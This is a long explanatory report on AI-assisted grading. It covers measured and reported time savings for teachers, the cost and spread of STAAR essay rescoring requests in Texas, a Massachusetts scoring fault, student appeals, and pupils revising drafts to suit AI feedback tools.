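The last column assumes that every contested error is corrected. Hand grading also leaves some students with wrong scores, so the column compares only different ways of using the software, not the software with a human grader.

Going from moderate to hasty checking saves the teacher about six and a half hours but leaves about seven more students with a wrong score. The teacher saves roughly one hour for each additional student with a wrong score.

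With these values, catching an error also takes the teacher more time, on average, than missing it. A caught error takes 8 minutes to correct. A missed one takes 15 minutes if the student contests it, but only three in ten students do, so the average is 4.5 minutes. Missing errors would take more time only if over 53 per cent of the affected students contested their scores. Students have little reason to contest a score that is too high, so missing that kind of error takes the teacher almost no time.

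The catch rates in the table are guesses, and the one for thorough checking is probably too high. The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, but they still corrected only about half of the error when a score was too harsh.

### What timed studies found

The clearest measured time saving comes from six ten-minute tests in two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 scored each handwritten answer five times, and a person then accepted or changed the highest score.

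To time this, the researchers had six experienced graders work on two questions each, with 30 answers per question. They graded both by hand and with the AI's score and reasons, and the researchers varied which method came first so that practice would not favour either. The time saving was about 23 per cent according to the paper's abstract and about 16 per cent according to its introduction. The researchers call the introduction's estimate conservative because graders working by hand had a spreadsheet already linked to the students' identities, which spared them some clerical work.

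Both figures are well below the 37 per cent saving in the illustrative account. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also tried to use disagreement among the five scores to find doubtful answers, but no cut-off reliably separated real errors from harmless variation, so a person still had to check every answer. Taking the highest of the five scores protects students from harsh errors but makes lenient ones more likely, and students rarely complain about those.

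*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) compared LLM-assisted grading of handwritten computer science assessments with grading on Gradescope, an online platform, in an introductory course with 166 students and four teaching assistants. It also reports a reduction with the LLM.

In the Michigan study, Lu and colleagues logged the time between an assistant's first and last action on each essay and found no saving with the AI. The assistants' average comments did grow from 157 words an essay to 286. All of the assistants interviewed called the AI's suggestions time-saving, and one said that giving feedback was "much quicker with the AI". They may have been comparing the time they spent with the time they would have needed to write that much themselves.

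In a field experiment at an American university, grading took slightly longer with AI help. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, followed 11 teaching assistants and 88 students through a machine learning course in autumn 2025. The teaching assistants scored every answer by hand, and comments were optional. For about half of the answers, chosen at random, a browser extension then showed them a comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

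When the assistants had a draft, the share of answers they commented on rose by 10.8 percentage points, and they spent an average of 10.6 seconds longer per answer, or about three hours for every 1,000 answers. On the answers they commented on, they were no faster with a draft than without one. "It takes me longer to also proof-read the template," one of them said. The assistants used the drafts for 60 per cent of their comments on the first assignment, 78 per cent on the second and 34 per cent on the fourth. One said they stopped reading the drafts near the end of term, when other deadlines were pressing.

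Mahinpei and colleagues measured only the time it takes to deal with comments, because people gave the scores. A teacher who also has to check the score has more to do.

Labelling texts for research is similar to grading, since a person reads a text and assigns it to a category. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave some of its labellers suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama, but the suggestions did not speed up their work as expected. Some labellers were slower, though they also had to rate each suggestion, which may account for the extra time.

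Estimates from a formula can be much more favourable. *Pensieve Grader* (2025), a paper on a tool for grading handwritten science and mathematics, gives time savings of 40 to 80 per cent. Its formula multiplies the average time to grade an answer by hand by the number of answers left after removing those the software graded correctly with high confidence, so the removed answers are assumed to take the teacher no time. But a teacher can't know which confident scores are correct without checking some of them, and the formula has no term for set-up or complaints. In the time account, this sets S and a to zero, and c to zero for every answer the software gets right with high confidence. The tool, now called Pensive, has graded more than 300,000 answers at over 20 institutions, according to *Assessing the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Pensive* (2026).

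### Set-up costs and class size

The Brussels timings compare grading speeds, so a school can learn little from them about the work that comes before grading. For each question, the researchers wrote a full worked solution and then a grading key with instructions for the model on how to award points. The key took more rounds of revision than any other part of the system.

One early grading key gave 4 of 10 points for "factoring correctly". GPT-5.1 gave credit for any factorisation in the student's work, even one that had nothing to do with solving the problem. The researchers learned to split solutions into small steps worth 2 or 3 points, to list the other methods they would accept, and to avoid phrases such as "partial credit".

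The Michigan instructors also had to rewrite their rubrics. One item required students to "perform a thorough welfare analysis" (who gains and who loses from a policy). The word "thorough" was clear to assistants who had taken the course, but it was not specific enough for GPT-4o. The instructors rewrote the item so that GPT-4o would check for an explanation of why the policy causes deadweight loss (value that nobody receives) and a mention that the loss is large.

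Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* also reports that, in a marking pilot at 38 British colleges and universities, the tools gave more accurate and consistent results when staff had written down their expectations clearly from the start. A teacher who skips this work saves set-up time but is likely to face more errors and slower checks later.

If the Brussels saving carried over to scripts that take ten minutes to grade by hand, graders would save 2.3 minutes a script at the higher figure and 1.6 at the lower. Two hours of set-up would then cancel the saving on the first 52 or 75 scripts.

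Set-up time matters more in small classes. With the illustrative values, 120 minutes of set-up adds about ten seconds a script in a group of 700, one minute in a group of 120 and four minutes in a class of 30, where the teacher saves only about 20 minutes in total. With 25 scripts or fewer, the teacher loses time.

Many school classes are that small. Teachers in the Washington pilot set 58 assessments and received 936 pieces of work, about 16 per assessment. At that size, with the other values unchanged, set-up has to take less than 75 minutes to be worthwhile.

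The Washington software could draft the rubric itself, which should shorten the set-up. Over 60 per cent of the 13 teachers who returned a survey could use its rubrics, most after minor changes. But Tian and colleagues report that 42 per cent said the software's feedback was not useful, and 18 per cent called it incorrect or misleading. A quick set-up does not help much if the teacher then has to rewrite the comments.

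Some preparation has to be done for every script. In Brussels, students filled in bubbles for the digits of their student number so that software could match each sheet to a student. Student numbers have no built-in protection against a wrongly filled bubble, so staff checked the matches by hand. This work counts towards c, not S, because the time it takes per script doesn't fall as the class grows.

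Teachers can reuse a rubric the next year, but they can't always reuse the software's tuning. In *CHiLLER*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) tested software from Stockholm University on a data mining exam with 976 answers. The software estimates how likely each score is to be correct. Estimates tuned on earlier years' exams were too high on the new one, so the researchers had to retune them with answers from the new exam that a teacher had graded.

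The test used 657 hand-graded answers to adapt the software and 139 to tune and check it, which left 180 for the software to score. It sent 29 of those back to the teacher. A teacher who followed the same split on a live exam would grade 825 of the 976 answers by hand, or 85 per cent. Those students need scores anyway, but the hand grading limits how much time the software can save on one exam. A smaller hand-graded sample might work nearly as well, and on a larger exam the software would save a larger share of the grading.

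The computing costs very little, and a school's main cost is staff time. Raikote and colleagues estimate that grading all 976 answers once with GPT-5.4 would cost 58 cents, not counting the text the model generates while reasoning.

One person often does the set-up while others benefit. *Can automation make feedback feel more human?* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes an economics module at King's College London with more than 700 students and 15 graduate teaching assistants. The assistants judged the work themselves and chose comments from a shared bank in Excel, and a program then assembled each student's feedback document. Markers valued having less clerical work, and they had no AI scores to check. But somebody has to maintain the comment bank and train new markers, and Dang and Nguyen warn that this can become invisible work for "one enthusiastic academic".

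### What teachers report

The most quoted figure on AI and teachers' time comes from a Gallup survey of American public school teachers. Maeve's *AI Grading for Teachers*, a software company's guide, reports that 60 per cent of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, and that the 30 per cent who used it every week saved an average of 5.9 hours a week. Gallup counts that as six weeks over a school year.

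The 5.9-hour figure is the teachers' own estimate and covers every use of AI, including lesson planning and making worksheets, so it doesn't measure how much time grading software saves. Weekly users are also likely to be the teachers who find AI most helpful. If the other 70 per cent saved nothing, the average across all teachers would be under two hours a week.

Educators Technology's *Best AI Grading Tools for Teachers in 2026* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of teachers say AI improves their grading and feedback. That figure concerns quality, not time saved. The Michigan assistants also thought their feedback was better, but they spent as long as before.

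Randomised trials of lesson planning have found smaller savings than Gallup's teachers report. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?* describes an English trial in which teachers with the assistant spent about 2.5 hours a week on planning, compared with 3.3 hours for those without it, a saving of about 49 minutes. Whittaker's *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning by 31%* reports an earlier trial with 259 teachers, in which those who had ChatGPT and a guide to using it saved 25 minutes, or 31 per cent. These trials cover only one task, so they don't contradict Gallup's 5.9 hours, but they suggest that a teacher would need similar savings on many other tasks to reach it.

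Teachers may also save time more easily on planning than on grading. They can skim a draft lesson and throw away what doesn't fit, but a score has to be right for a particular student, and they can't check that without reading the work.

In a British survey, YouGov questioned 1,033 teachers in June 2026 for Bett, an educational technology show. Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, reports that among teachers who use AI, 51 per cent said their workload had fallen and 35 per cent said their hours had, while 55 per cent worked the same hours as before and 4 per cent worked more. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reports that one in ten said AI had added to their workload.

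The gap between workload and hours fits the Michigan results, where assistants felt the AI saved them time but the logs showed no saving. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* attributes the British gap to teachers spending the freed time on other work. A teacher may also find editing a draft less tiring than writing one, even if it takes as long.

The survey found that about 80 per cent of British teachers now use AI regularly, twice the share of a year earlier. Yet teachers in England still work nearly 50 hours a week, and their workload has stayed stable this year, according to Chantler-Hicks (2026), *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high*, which covers the Department for Education's annual survey. This is weak evidence that AI saves no time, because if 35 per cent of the 80 per cent each worked two hours less a week, the average would fall by only about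 half an hour, which other changes in schools could easily hide.

None of these surveys separates grading from other tasks or asks how carefully teachers check the AI's output. A teacher who approves scores almost without reading them will truthfully report saving a lot of time.

### Richer feedback for the same hours

Tom Moule of Jisc told Times Higher Education that even if AI saves no time, it lets academics "do more with the same". On this view, a school should compare what students get from an hour of a teacher's time with and without AI, and AI that saves no time can still be worth using.

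In Michigan, students who received comments written with AI help scored 5 percentage points higher on their final drafts than students who received ordinary feedback, after allowing for the quality of the first draft. That is about the same as meeting two more items on the rubric. However, the software that scored the drafts used the same method as the software that advised the assistants who wrote the comments, so the scores may have favored students who followed the software's suggestions. The two groups did equally well on a test of the course material after revising.

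The machine learning students benefited mainly by receiving more comments. Experts compared 105 pairs of comments on answers with the same score. They preferred the comment from the AI-assisted group in 65 pairs and the other comment in 4, usually by a small margin. Students rated the two kinds equally useful. The drafts also helped the assistants catch their own mistakes. After reading them, the assistants said they would have given a lower score on 3.9 per cent of answers.

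Longer comments can make AI grading seem to save more time than it does. Suppose a teacher normally spends 10 minutes on a script and would need 14 minutes to write comments as long as the AI's. If checking and editing the AI's work takes 10.3 minutes, the software seems to save 3.7 minutes a script. But the teacher would never have written the longer comments, so each script actually takes 0.3 minutes more than before. The value of the longer comments depends on whether students read them. Some of the Michigan assistants shortened the AI's comments, and one said that busy students skip long ones.

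Students may also get their feedback sooner, even if the teacher's hours don't change. An English teacher in the Washington pilot usually took two to three weeks to return written work, and the students liked the idea of getting a grade quickly. But if the teacher checks every comment first, students have to wait until the whole pile is done. Much of the speed therefore comes from letting students see the AI's comments unchecked.

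That is easier to accept for practice work, which Jisc found to be the most effective and least risky use of AI in marking. A student can question or ignore a poor comment on a draft and still revise the work. When the score counts towards a final grade, a longer comment does not help a student whose score is wrong, and it gives the teacher more to read before releasing the result.

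## Rescoring state exams after results are released

A state can correct a wrong exam score after it releases the results. Texas mostly does this one essay at a time, when a school district asks for a second reading. In Massachusetts in 2025, one teacher's complaint led the state to correct the scores of about 1,400 essays at once.

### How a Texas essay gets a second reading

District testing coordinators get the results first and teachers see them a few days later, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. Since spring 2026, staff have been able to download the written answers of a whole class, school or district in one file, which makes it easier to search for wrong scores. The agency announced this change in August 2025.

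The coordinator then files a request for each test in the state's online system. Each request must include a purchase order number. The district owes the $50 fee only if the score doesn't go up. The agency bills the district and will not split the invoice between schools, so a principal who wants a rescore needs the district to agree to pay.

Districts can contest scores given by human graders as well as those from the scoring engine. A second reading can raise a score or leave it unchanged but can't lower it, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* (2024), a guide from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional support centres for schools. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports the same rule.

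Texas grades every school and district from A to F, largely on STAAR results. A score raised by rescoring counts for the student, but it counts toward the school's rating only if the district requested the rescore by the deadline. For the June 2025 tests, the Texas Education Agency gave districts one week to file, from 29 July to 4 August.

Districts received the first results of the December 2025 tests on 15 January 2026 and had two weeks, until 29 January, to request rescoring. Families could see the results online only from 28 January, the day before the deadline. The agency scheduled the final figures for 23 March, more than nine weeks after the first results. After the spring tests, new scores arrive weeks after the school year has ended.

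Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has also automatically rescored the essay on a reading test when the student is within one point of the next performance level, such as the one that counts as a pass. Districts pay nothing for this and can still request rescoring for other students. House Bill 8, a state law, requires automatic hand rescoring only from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency started early, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* (an ECR, or extended constructed response, is an essay).

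The Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports* explains that districts get a report with each student's original and new essay scores on a scale from 0 to 10. The agency's January 2026 notice on automatic rescoring did not repeat the promise that scores can't fall.

### Requests and raised scores

Rescoring requests have grown quickly. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026), published in the Texas Tribune, reports the agency's figures for reading tests. The number of raised scores for 2025 comes from the Longview News-Journal, which published it in late July while the agency was still reviewing some of the tests.

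| Reading tests | Rescoring requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July | About 28% |
| Spring 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

The increase in rescoring requests does not mean that scoring became 23 times worse in two years. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that districts used to request rescoring rarely, and that superintendents and the media had since spread the word. Rachel White, an education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, sees a trust problem, with more teachers reading their students' essays and disagreeing with the scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). Both may be right. The fall in the share of successful requests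 fits Matney's explanation, because districts that file more requests will usually include weaker cases.

The 2024 figure is an unreliable baseline because Dallas alone counted more than 4,600 answers sent for review that year, more than the agency's total for the whole state. Dallas may have counted answers while the state counted tests, or it may have included other subjects or exam dates. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 figures is safer.

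It is also unclear whether the 13,300 raised scores include those raised by automatic rescoring. The 64,489 requests almost certainly leave out automatic rescores, since districts don't request them. If the raised scores include them, less than 21 per cent of requests led to a higher score.

### Why the success rate is not an error rate

As with the Estonian students' appeals, the success rate doesn't apply to the typical essay, because districts send in the tests whose scores look too low. An agency official made this point in 2025 to Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district in West Texas, after she complained about the scores.

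Because rescoring in Texas can't lower a score, ordinary disagreement between readers can only raise it. Two people scoring the same Texas essay disagree on a given part of the rubric about 27 to 40 per cent of the time. If the second reader is as likely to go higher as lower, a second reading will raise the score on that part for about 13 to 20 per cent of essays, even when both readers are competent people. A success rate of 21 per cent is not far above what this disagreement would produce.

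The rate could also understate the problem, because rescorers who can see the first score may correct too little of the error, as the Greek teachers did.

People had originally given 42 per cent of the raised scores, although they first score only about a quarter of all answers. On those figures, a person's score was about twice as likely as the engine's to be raised. That doesn't mean the engine grades better, because people get the answers on which its confidence is lowest. The reported totals also don't include how many of the requests concerned answers that people had scored. But people had given about 5,600 of the raised scores, so scoring every essay by hand would not end rescoring.

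The 2025 results for third-graders are much harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests, and 85 per cent came back with higher scores. In nearly 40 per cent of cases, the score rose by 4 points or more on the ten-point scale. Across the state, about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. If second readers were as likely to lower a score as to raise it, at most half of the essays would go up. Careful selection by districts could raise that share above half, but it doesn't easily explain so many increases of 4 points or more.

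Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, asked, "What happened in third grade?" The official who wrote to Rinehart attributed the differences to the scoring scale and the variability of judging writing, and said they were "not a function of automated scoring itself". That explanation does not account for jumps this large, though it may be true of most rescores. The reports don't establish whether the engine or people gave those third-graders their first scores.

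Texas districts had already tried to use rescoring results in a 2024 lawsuit against the state's education commissioner. In July 2025 Chief Justice Scott Brister rejected the argument, writing that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". He has a point about a typical rescore, because a person's disagreement with the engine doesn't prove an error when people disagree with each other this often. A consistent pattern of large increases in a single grade is better evidence of error, and an agency could test it by having two people score a random sample of the essays without seeing the first scores.

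### The state's case for the engine

The state's main argument against hand scoring is its cost. Jake Kobersky, the agency's spokesperson, told Menchaca that it would need four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The Austin Chronicle reports that the agency used roughly 15,000 scorers in 2023 and hired almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, for a net saving of about $9.8 million. That saving is the change in spending between the two years, whereas Kobersky's figure estimates the extra cost of scoring the present test by hand.

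Rescoring offsets part of this saving. If all 13,300 raised scores came from requests, about 51,200 of the 64,489 requests in 2026 failed, and districts owed about $2.6 million in fees, or 13 to 17 per cent of the $15 million to $20 million saved. Districts also pay the staff who pick out the essays. At ten minutes each, the requests would take about 10,700 hours, or five to six years of full-time work for one person, not counting the essays that staff read and decided not to send. The engine still saves more money than these corrections cost, but the state keeps the saving while the districts pay the fees and do the work.

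The $50 fee also looks high for a single reading. The estimated cost of scoring everything by hand is about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who took the reading tests. An individual rescore involves more administration than one in a large batch, but the gap suggests that the fee mainly discourages weak requests.

The second argument for automated scoring is faster results. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the version of House Bill 8 that reached the Senate in August 2025 would give the agency two business days after a testing window ends to send schools their results, with an exception for automatic rescoring. It would also move the end-of-year writing test to the first half of April, while the other tests stay in May. If scoring can start as soon as students finish writing, the agency would have more than six weeks to score the essays, so speed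 would be a weaker reason to avoid human scorers.

Human rescoring causes some delay. In January 2026, the first results file for the December tests was incomplete for students whose essays had gone to automatic rescoring, and the agency planned to send the complete file eight days later.

The third argument is that very few scores change. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026), a republished version of Menchaca's story, reports that less than 0.5 per cent of the open-ended reading answers changed score in 2026. The figure is accurate, but it isn't an error rate, because it counts only the scores that someone challenged successfully or that an automatic rule sent back. Districts requested a second reading for about 2 per cent of the tests. If a second reader raised the scores on one in ten of the others, more than 300,000 tests would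 gain points, and a similar number would probably lose them.

The agency also compares the engine with human scorers throughout the scoring period. It told The Austin Chronicle that if the engine does not match them closely enough, it stops scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected answers. David DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, does not consider the rescoring results decisive evidence against the engine, but he wrote to the Chronicle that "people stop checking" and worries that monitoring will weaken over time.

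### A correction that districts did not have to request

In September 2026, Texas raised the scores of about 27,200 students in a separate correction unrelated to the scoring engine. It concerned "text entry" questions, where students type a number, a word or a short phrase, and fixed rules determine whether the answer is right. Each year the agency's content experts look for answers that deserve credit but don't fit the rules. For example, they may accept "ferst" for "first". The changes affected some students in grades 6 to 8 and some who took the high school English I exam, as The Texas Tribune reported.

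The experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams, raised the scores on 1.7 per cent of them and lowered none. Nine schools and five districts got a better rating, and the agency updated the ratings itself, so no one had to appeal. Central Middle School in Galveston gained six points and moved from a D to a C.

This review helped about twice as many students as the 64,489 requests did, and the districts paid nothing. Such a review is probably much easier with short answers, because thousands of students may type the same word and an expert can make one decision for all of them, while each essay has to be read separately. Part of the difference is also that the agency itself looked for errors in every exam in the review, including those from districts that have never filed a request.

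### One teacher and 1,400 essays in Massachusetts

Massachusetts gives districts preliminary results from its state exam, MCAS, and a period to report problems. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores did not match the students' essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in Lowell, looked at three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

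The district told the state education department, and Cognia, the company that runs the test, investigated. Cognia traced the scores to a temporary technical fault and arranged for the affected essays to be rescored. The department had solved the problem by early August. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, published by Boston.com, reports that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19 per cent, were affected across 145 districts. The department's average of one or two students per district doesn't fit those totals, which work out to nearly ten essays per district.

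The correction came before most families received the full reports, which usually arrive in the autumn. It also reached students whose teachers had noticed nothing, because the errors had a common cause in the software and the company could look for every affected essay. A Texas rescore corrects one test and gives the district no information about the others.

The routine check had not led the department to the fault before the preliminary results went out. If the 10 per cent of essays that people check were a random sample, about 140 of the 1,400 faulty scores would have been among the roughly 75,000 checked. If the engine and the people ordinarily give different scores to 30 per cent of essays, about as often as two people do on some Texas essays, they would disagree on about 22,500 of the checked essays without any fault, and another 140 would hardly change that figure. A check that measures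 average agreement can therefore miss a fault like this, even when it turns a six into a zero. Reading the checked essays with the largest disagreements first would be more likely to reveal it.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people check one essay in ten may not yet be enough for such high-stakes results. Checking more essays would help catch rare faults, but only if someone looks at the individual essays.

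When the routine check misses a fault, it is found only if someone notices it, and a large fault is much more likely to be noticed than a small one. If a teacher had a one in a thousand chance of spotting and reporting each wrong score, the chance of at least one report would be about 75 per cent with 1,400 wrong scores and about 5 per cent with 50. The Lowell case is reassuring about large faults, but small ones could go on for years without a complaint.

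If the Massachusetts fault had raised scores instead of lowering them, it might well have gone unnoticed, because teachers and parents rarely question a high score.

### Which districts can contest their scores

More than 250 Texas districts and charter school networks filed rescoring requests in 2026, and nearly 90 per cent of them got at least one reading score raised. Texas has about 1,200 districts and charter systems, so about four in five filed nothing. Some of them may have read their students' essays and agreed with the scores. Others may not have had the staff to read them or the money to risk, or may not have known they could file. The published totals do not separate these groups.

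Filing rescore requests can take a large district a lot of staff time. If staff spent three minutes on each of the 5,100 tests that Dallas submitted in 2026, they would need 255 hours, or more than six people working full time for a week. That doesn't include time spent reading tests they chose not to submit. A small district has fewer essays to read but may have no one to spare in late July.

The cost of each raised score depends on how well a district chooses which tests to have rescored. This table shows what several districts have paid for each score that went up, assuming the agency charged $50 for every failed request. Arlington's share covers grades 3 to 8, but its total also includes high school tests.

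| District and year | Requests | Share raised | Fees per raised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 | 43% | $66 |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% | $93 |
| Dallas, 2026 | More than 5,100 | 34% | $97 |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | 37% | $85 |
| Arlington, 2025 | 4,370 | 25% | $150 |
| All of Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | 21% | About $190 |

Alpine, with about 900 students, did as well as Dallas, and its bill would have been about $2,500. So a small district can use the process, and the fee per test does not favour large ones. But Dallas had to be ready to pay $255,000 in 2026 if every request failed, and probably owed about $168,000. A district that is cutting staff may not take that risk even if the odds are good. Who files doesn't depend on wealth alone, though. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most students come from low-income families, said that few parents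 at his school would put up $50 themselves and that he was grateful that the district took the risk.

Rescoring can raise a school's rating. Dallas officials estimated that requested and automatic rescores together raised the ratings of five schools before the 2026 ratings came out, one from a D to a C and four from a C to a B. For a struggling school, a higher rating matters far more than the rescoring fees, because five failing years in a row can lead the state to replace the district's elected board.

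Even a district with the money and staff to request rescoring may not get a timely correction. Arlington, a district near Fort Worth with 72 rated schools, sent in its 4,370 requests in June 2025. In late July the agency told the district that a problem on the state's side would keep the new scores out of that year's ratings, which came out in mid-August. The district appealed, saying that five of its schools had received lower ratings than they deserved, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025). Reports put the cost at more than $200,000. The district would have owed $218,500 if no score had risen, so the final amount was probably lower than reported. The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 Arlington schools got higher scores in December 2025, six months after the district filed, and that some ratings rose by a whole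 letter.

Ratings also become less comparable when some districts request more rescores than others. Suppose two schools' students write equally well, and their first scores contain the same mix of harsh and lenient errors. One district submits 100 essays from its school, of which 20 come back with higher scores, and pays $4,000 for the other 80. The other district submits none. The first school now has fewer harsh errors but all of its lenient ones, so its average is probably too high, and it may get a better rating than the second for the same work. Because the boundaries between ratings are fixed, one extra point can change a rating. The Southwest district, for example, moved from a C to a B in the text entry correction when its score rose from 79 to 80.

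Districts also have little reason to request rescoring when a higher score would make no practical difference. North East, a district in San Antonio, reviewed its students' scores and decided that requests would not help its scores or ratings. Another district used the automatic process as a guide and filed requests for students two points short of the next level. These choices make sense on a limited budget, but they can leave a student who is far from any cut-off with an essay score that is several points too low.

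Automatic rescoring removes part of the inequality because it reaches students in every district without a form or a fee. But it covers only essays by students who scored just below a cutoff score. The agency does not reread the essays of students who narrowly passed, some of them because of a lenient error. The rule can therefore raise the pass rate but not lower it, even if the rescorers are fair.

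## What wrong scores cost students, and who asks for a correction

In Texas, a school district requests and pays for a rescore. In most college courses, the student has to notice the error, decide whether a complaint is worth the trouble, write it and wait for an answer.

### Contesting a score and waiting for the answer

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where AI graded 247 students on programs they had written. After handing in a program, each student typed answers to an AI examiner's questions about it. A second model scored the answers, which made up three quarters of the grade, and a third scored the code. Students could appeal by email within a week, giving reasons, and the teaching assistants decided the appeals after the exam period. The three exercises produced 461 grades, and 21 students filed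 23 appeals. The assistants upheld 16 of them, two only in part.

Thirteen of the appeals came from a single mistake. The course staff had supplied a faulty file with the third exercise, which caused the software to take points off 148 of the 216 programs. The course then added 7 points to the code score of every affected student, including those who had not appealed.

Fewer than one in ten of the affected students had complained. The estimate of teachers' time assumed that students contest three in ten missed errors, which may be too many, at least for small errors. This error was small because 7 points on the code score change the exercise grade by less than 2 points. If the staff had corrected scores only for students who appealed, at least 135 students would have kept a wrong score.

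Students more often asked to take the exam again. Staff granted every such request, and 54 of the 247 students retook at least one exam. The median gain was 11 points on the answers, or about 8 on the grade. Some of that gain was probably luck, because students tend to ask for a second attempt when the first went unusually badly. Retaking an exam takes more work than sending an email, because the student has to book another slot and answer questions for up to 16 minutes. It is also riskier, because the last score counts even if it is lower. If the first score was wrong, the student has done extra work because of the software's error, and the staff may never learn of the error.

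### When the wrong score is a fail

A wrong score does the most harm when it puts a student below the pass mark. The student may have to repeat a course, take remedial classes instead of an elective, or miss the deadline for a university place. Correcting the score later doesn't restore the lost time. A student wrongly failed on a Texas test, for example, could spend the weeks before the correction in extra classes.

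There is little evidence on how wrong scores affect students. The grading studies described so far count wrong scores, but none tracked what happened to the students who received them. They do show how easily a wrong score can turn a pass into a fail.

The University of Passau in Germany had a person and three AI systems mark law students' answers to a practice exam in June 2026, and asked the students to compare the results. One student in Universität Passau's *Evaluation KI-Korrektur* (2026) reported 3 points, a fail, from the human marker and 6, 8 and 8 from the AI systems. The student thought the human marker had given no credit for material that the answer did cover. Another student also got 3 points from the person but passed with 5 from one of the AI systems. This student thought the AI was wrong, because it often gave full credit while pointing out a mistake, and warned that anyone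 relying on it would overestimate their own ability.

A false pass can therefore be costly too. A student who believes it may stop revising and then fail the real exam.

### Revising work to suit the software

Feedback on a draft can mislead a student even when no grade is at stake. *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?* (Mühlhoff and Quägwer, 2026) tested two tools sold to German schools. FelloFish comments on a pupil's draft and then rates the revised version against the teacher's criteria. Edaira, formerly NotenCopilot, helps teachers grade. The test used ten invented pupil texts, most of them arguing for or against lowering the voting age to 14.

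They revised each of nine of these texts in three ways and had FelloFish rate each result. They pasted in the tool's own example sentences, followed the same advice in different words, or ignored the advice and improved the text as they saw fit. On average, the pasted versions scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the reworded ones and 13.6 points higher than the independent revisions. The largest gap between a pasted version and an independent one was 38 points. No reworded version scored higher than its pasted counterpart, and one tied.

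Critics, including FelloFish's founder, have since objected to the studies. In *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* (2026), lead researcher Mühlhoff accepts two objections to this test. No independent expert had confirmed that the pasted and reworded versions were equally good, and each version was scored only once. The second point matters because FelloFish's ratings of the same text, submitted ten times, differed by as much as 24 points. Mühlhoff now calls the result a serious hint, not proof.

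Luck alone is a poor explanation, however. Pasting scored higher than paraphrasing on eight texts and tied on one. If each were equally likely to score higher, pasting would win all eight untied comparisons about once in 256 tries. More likely, the tool favours its own wording, or its sentences were better than the researchers' paraphrases. In either case, a pupil who wants a high rating has a reason to paste. One of the test texts was three sentences long, and after a single round of pasting it contained more of the tool's writing than the pupil's.

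Edaira's advice sometimes led to lower scores. The researchers revised three texts over five rounds, following its suggestions each time. Two texts started with very good scores and ended with lower ones. The third, which was three sentences long, improved at first, but then its score went up and down without reaching the top. Edaira's ratings of an identical text varied by up to 35 points, so some of the movement may be chance, but a pupil whose score drops after following the advice has no way to know that.

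Marking wrong answers as right may do more harm than marking right answers as wrong. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers deliberately made an automatic grader give wrong verdicts. Accepting wrong answers harmed learning, because students were less likely to suspect a mistake in their favour. Rejecting right answers harmed only some students, while others, who were probably more engaged in the task, were not much affected.

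Experience also helps students resist bad advice, and beginners, who need feedback most, are the least able to tell when it is wrong. One of the Passau students said that an AI system repeatedly criticised the structure of an answer that followed what the student had learned in class. The student wrote that, with less experience, they would have found the criticism convincing and very unsettling.

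### Who asks for a correction

The best evidence on who contests a grade comes from courses that people graded. Li and Zafar (2023), in *Ask and You Shall Receive?*, used records from a large public university and found that male students were 18.6 per cent more likely than female students to receive a favourable grade change from an instructor. If 100 of women's grades went up, about 119 would go up among the same number of men's grades. In their surveys, regrade requests were common and men made more of them. In an experiment with real money, men were also willing to pay more to have their work regraded.

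The university records count grade changes, and some of these may have raised grades that were already right. The gap between men and women therefore does not directly measure the errors left in women's grades. But if instructors misgrade men and women equally often, and requests are the main way to correct a grade, more errors will remain in women's grades.

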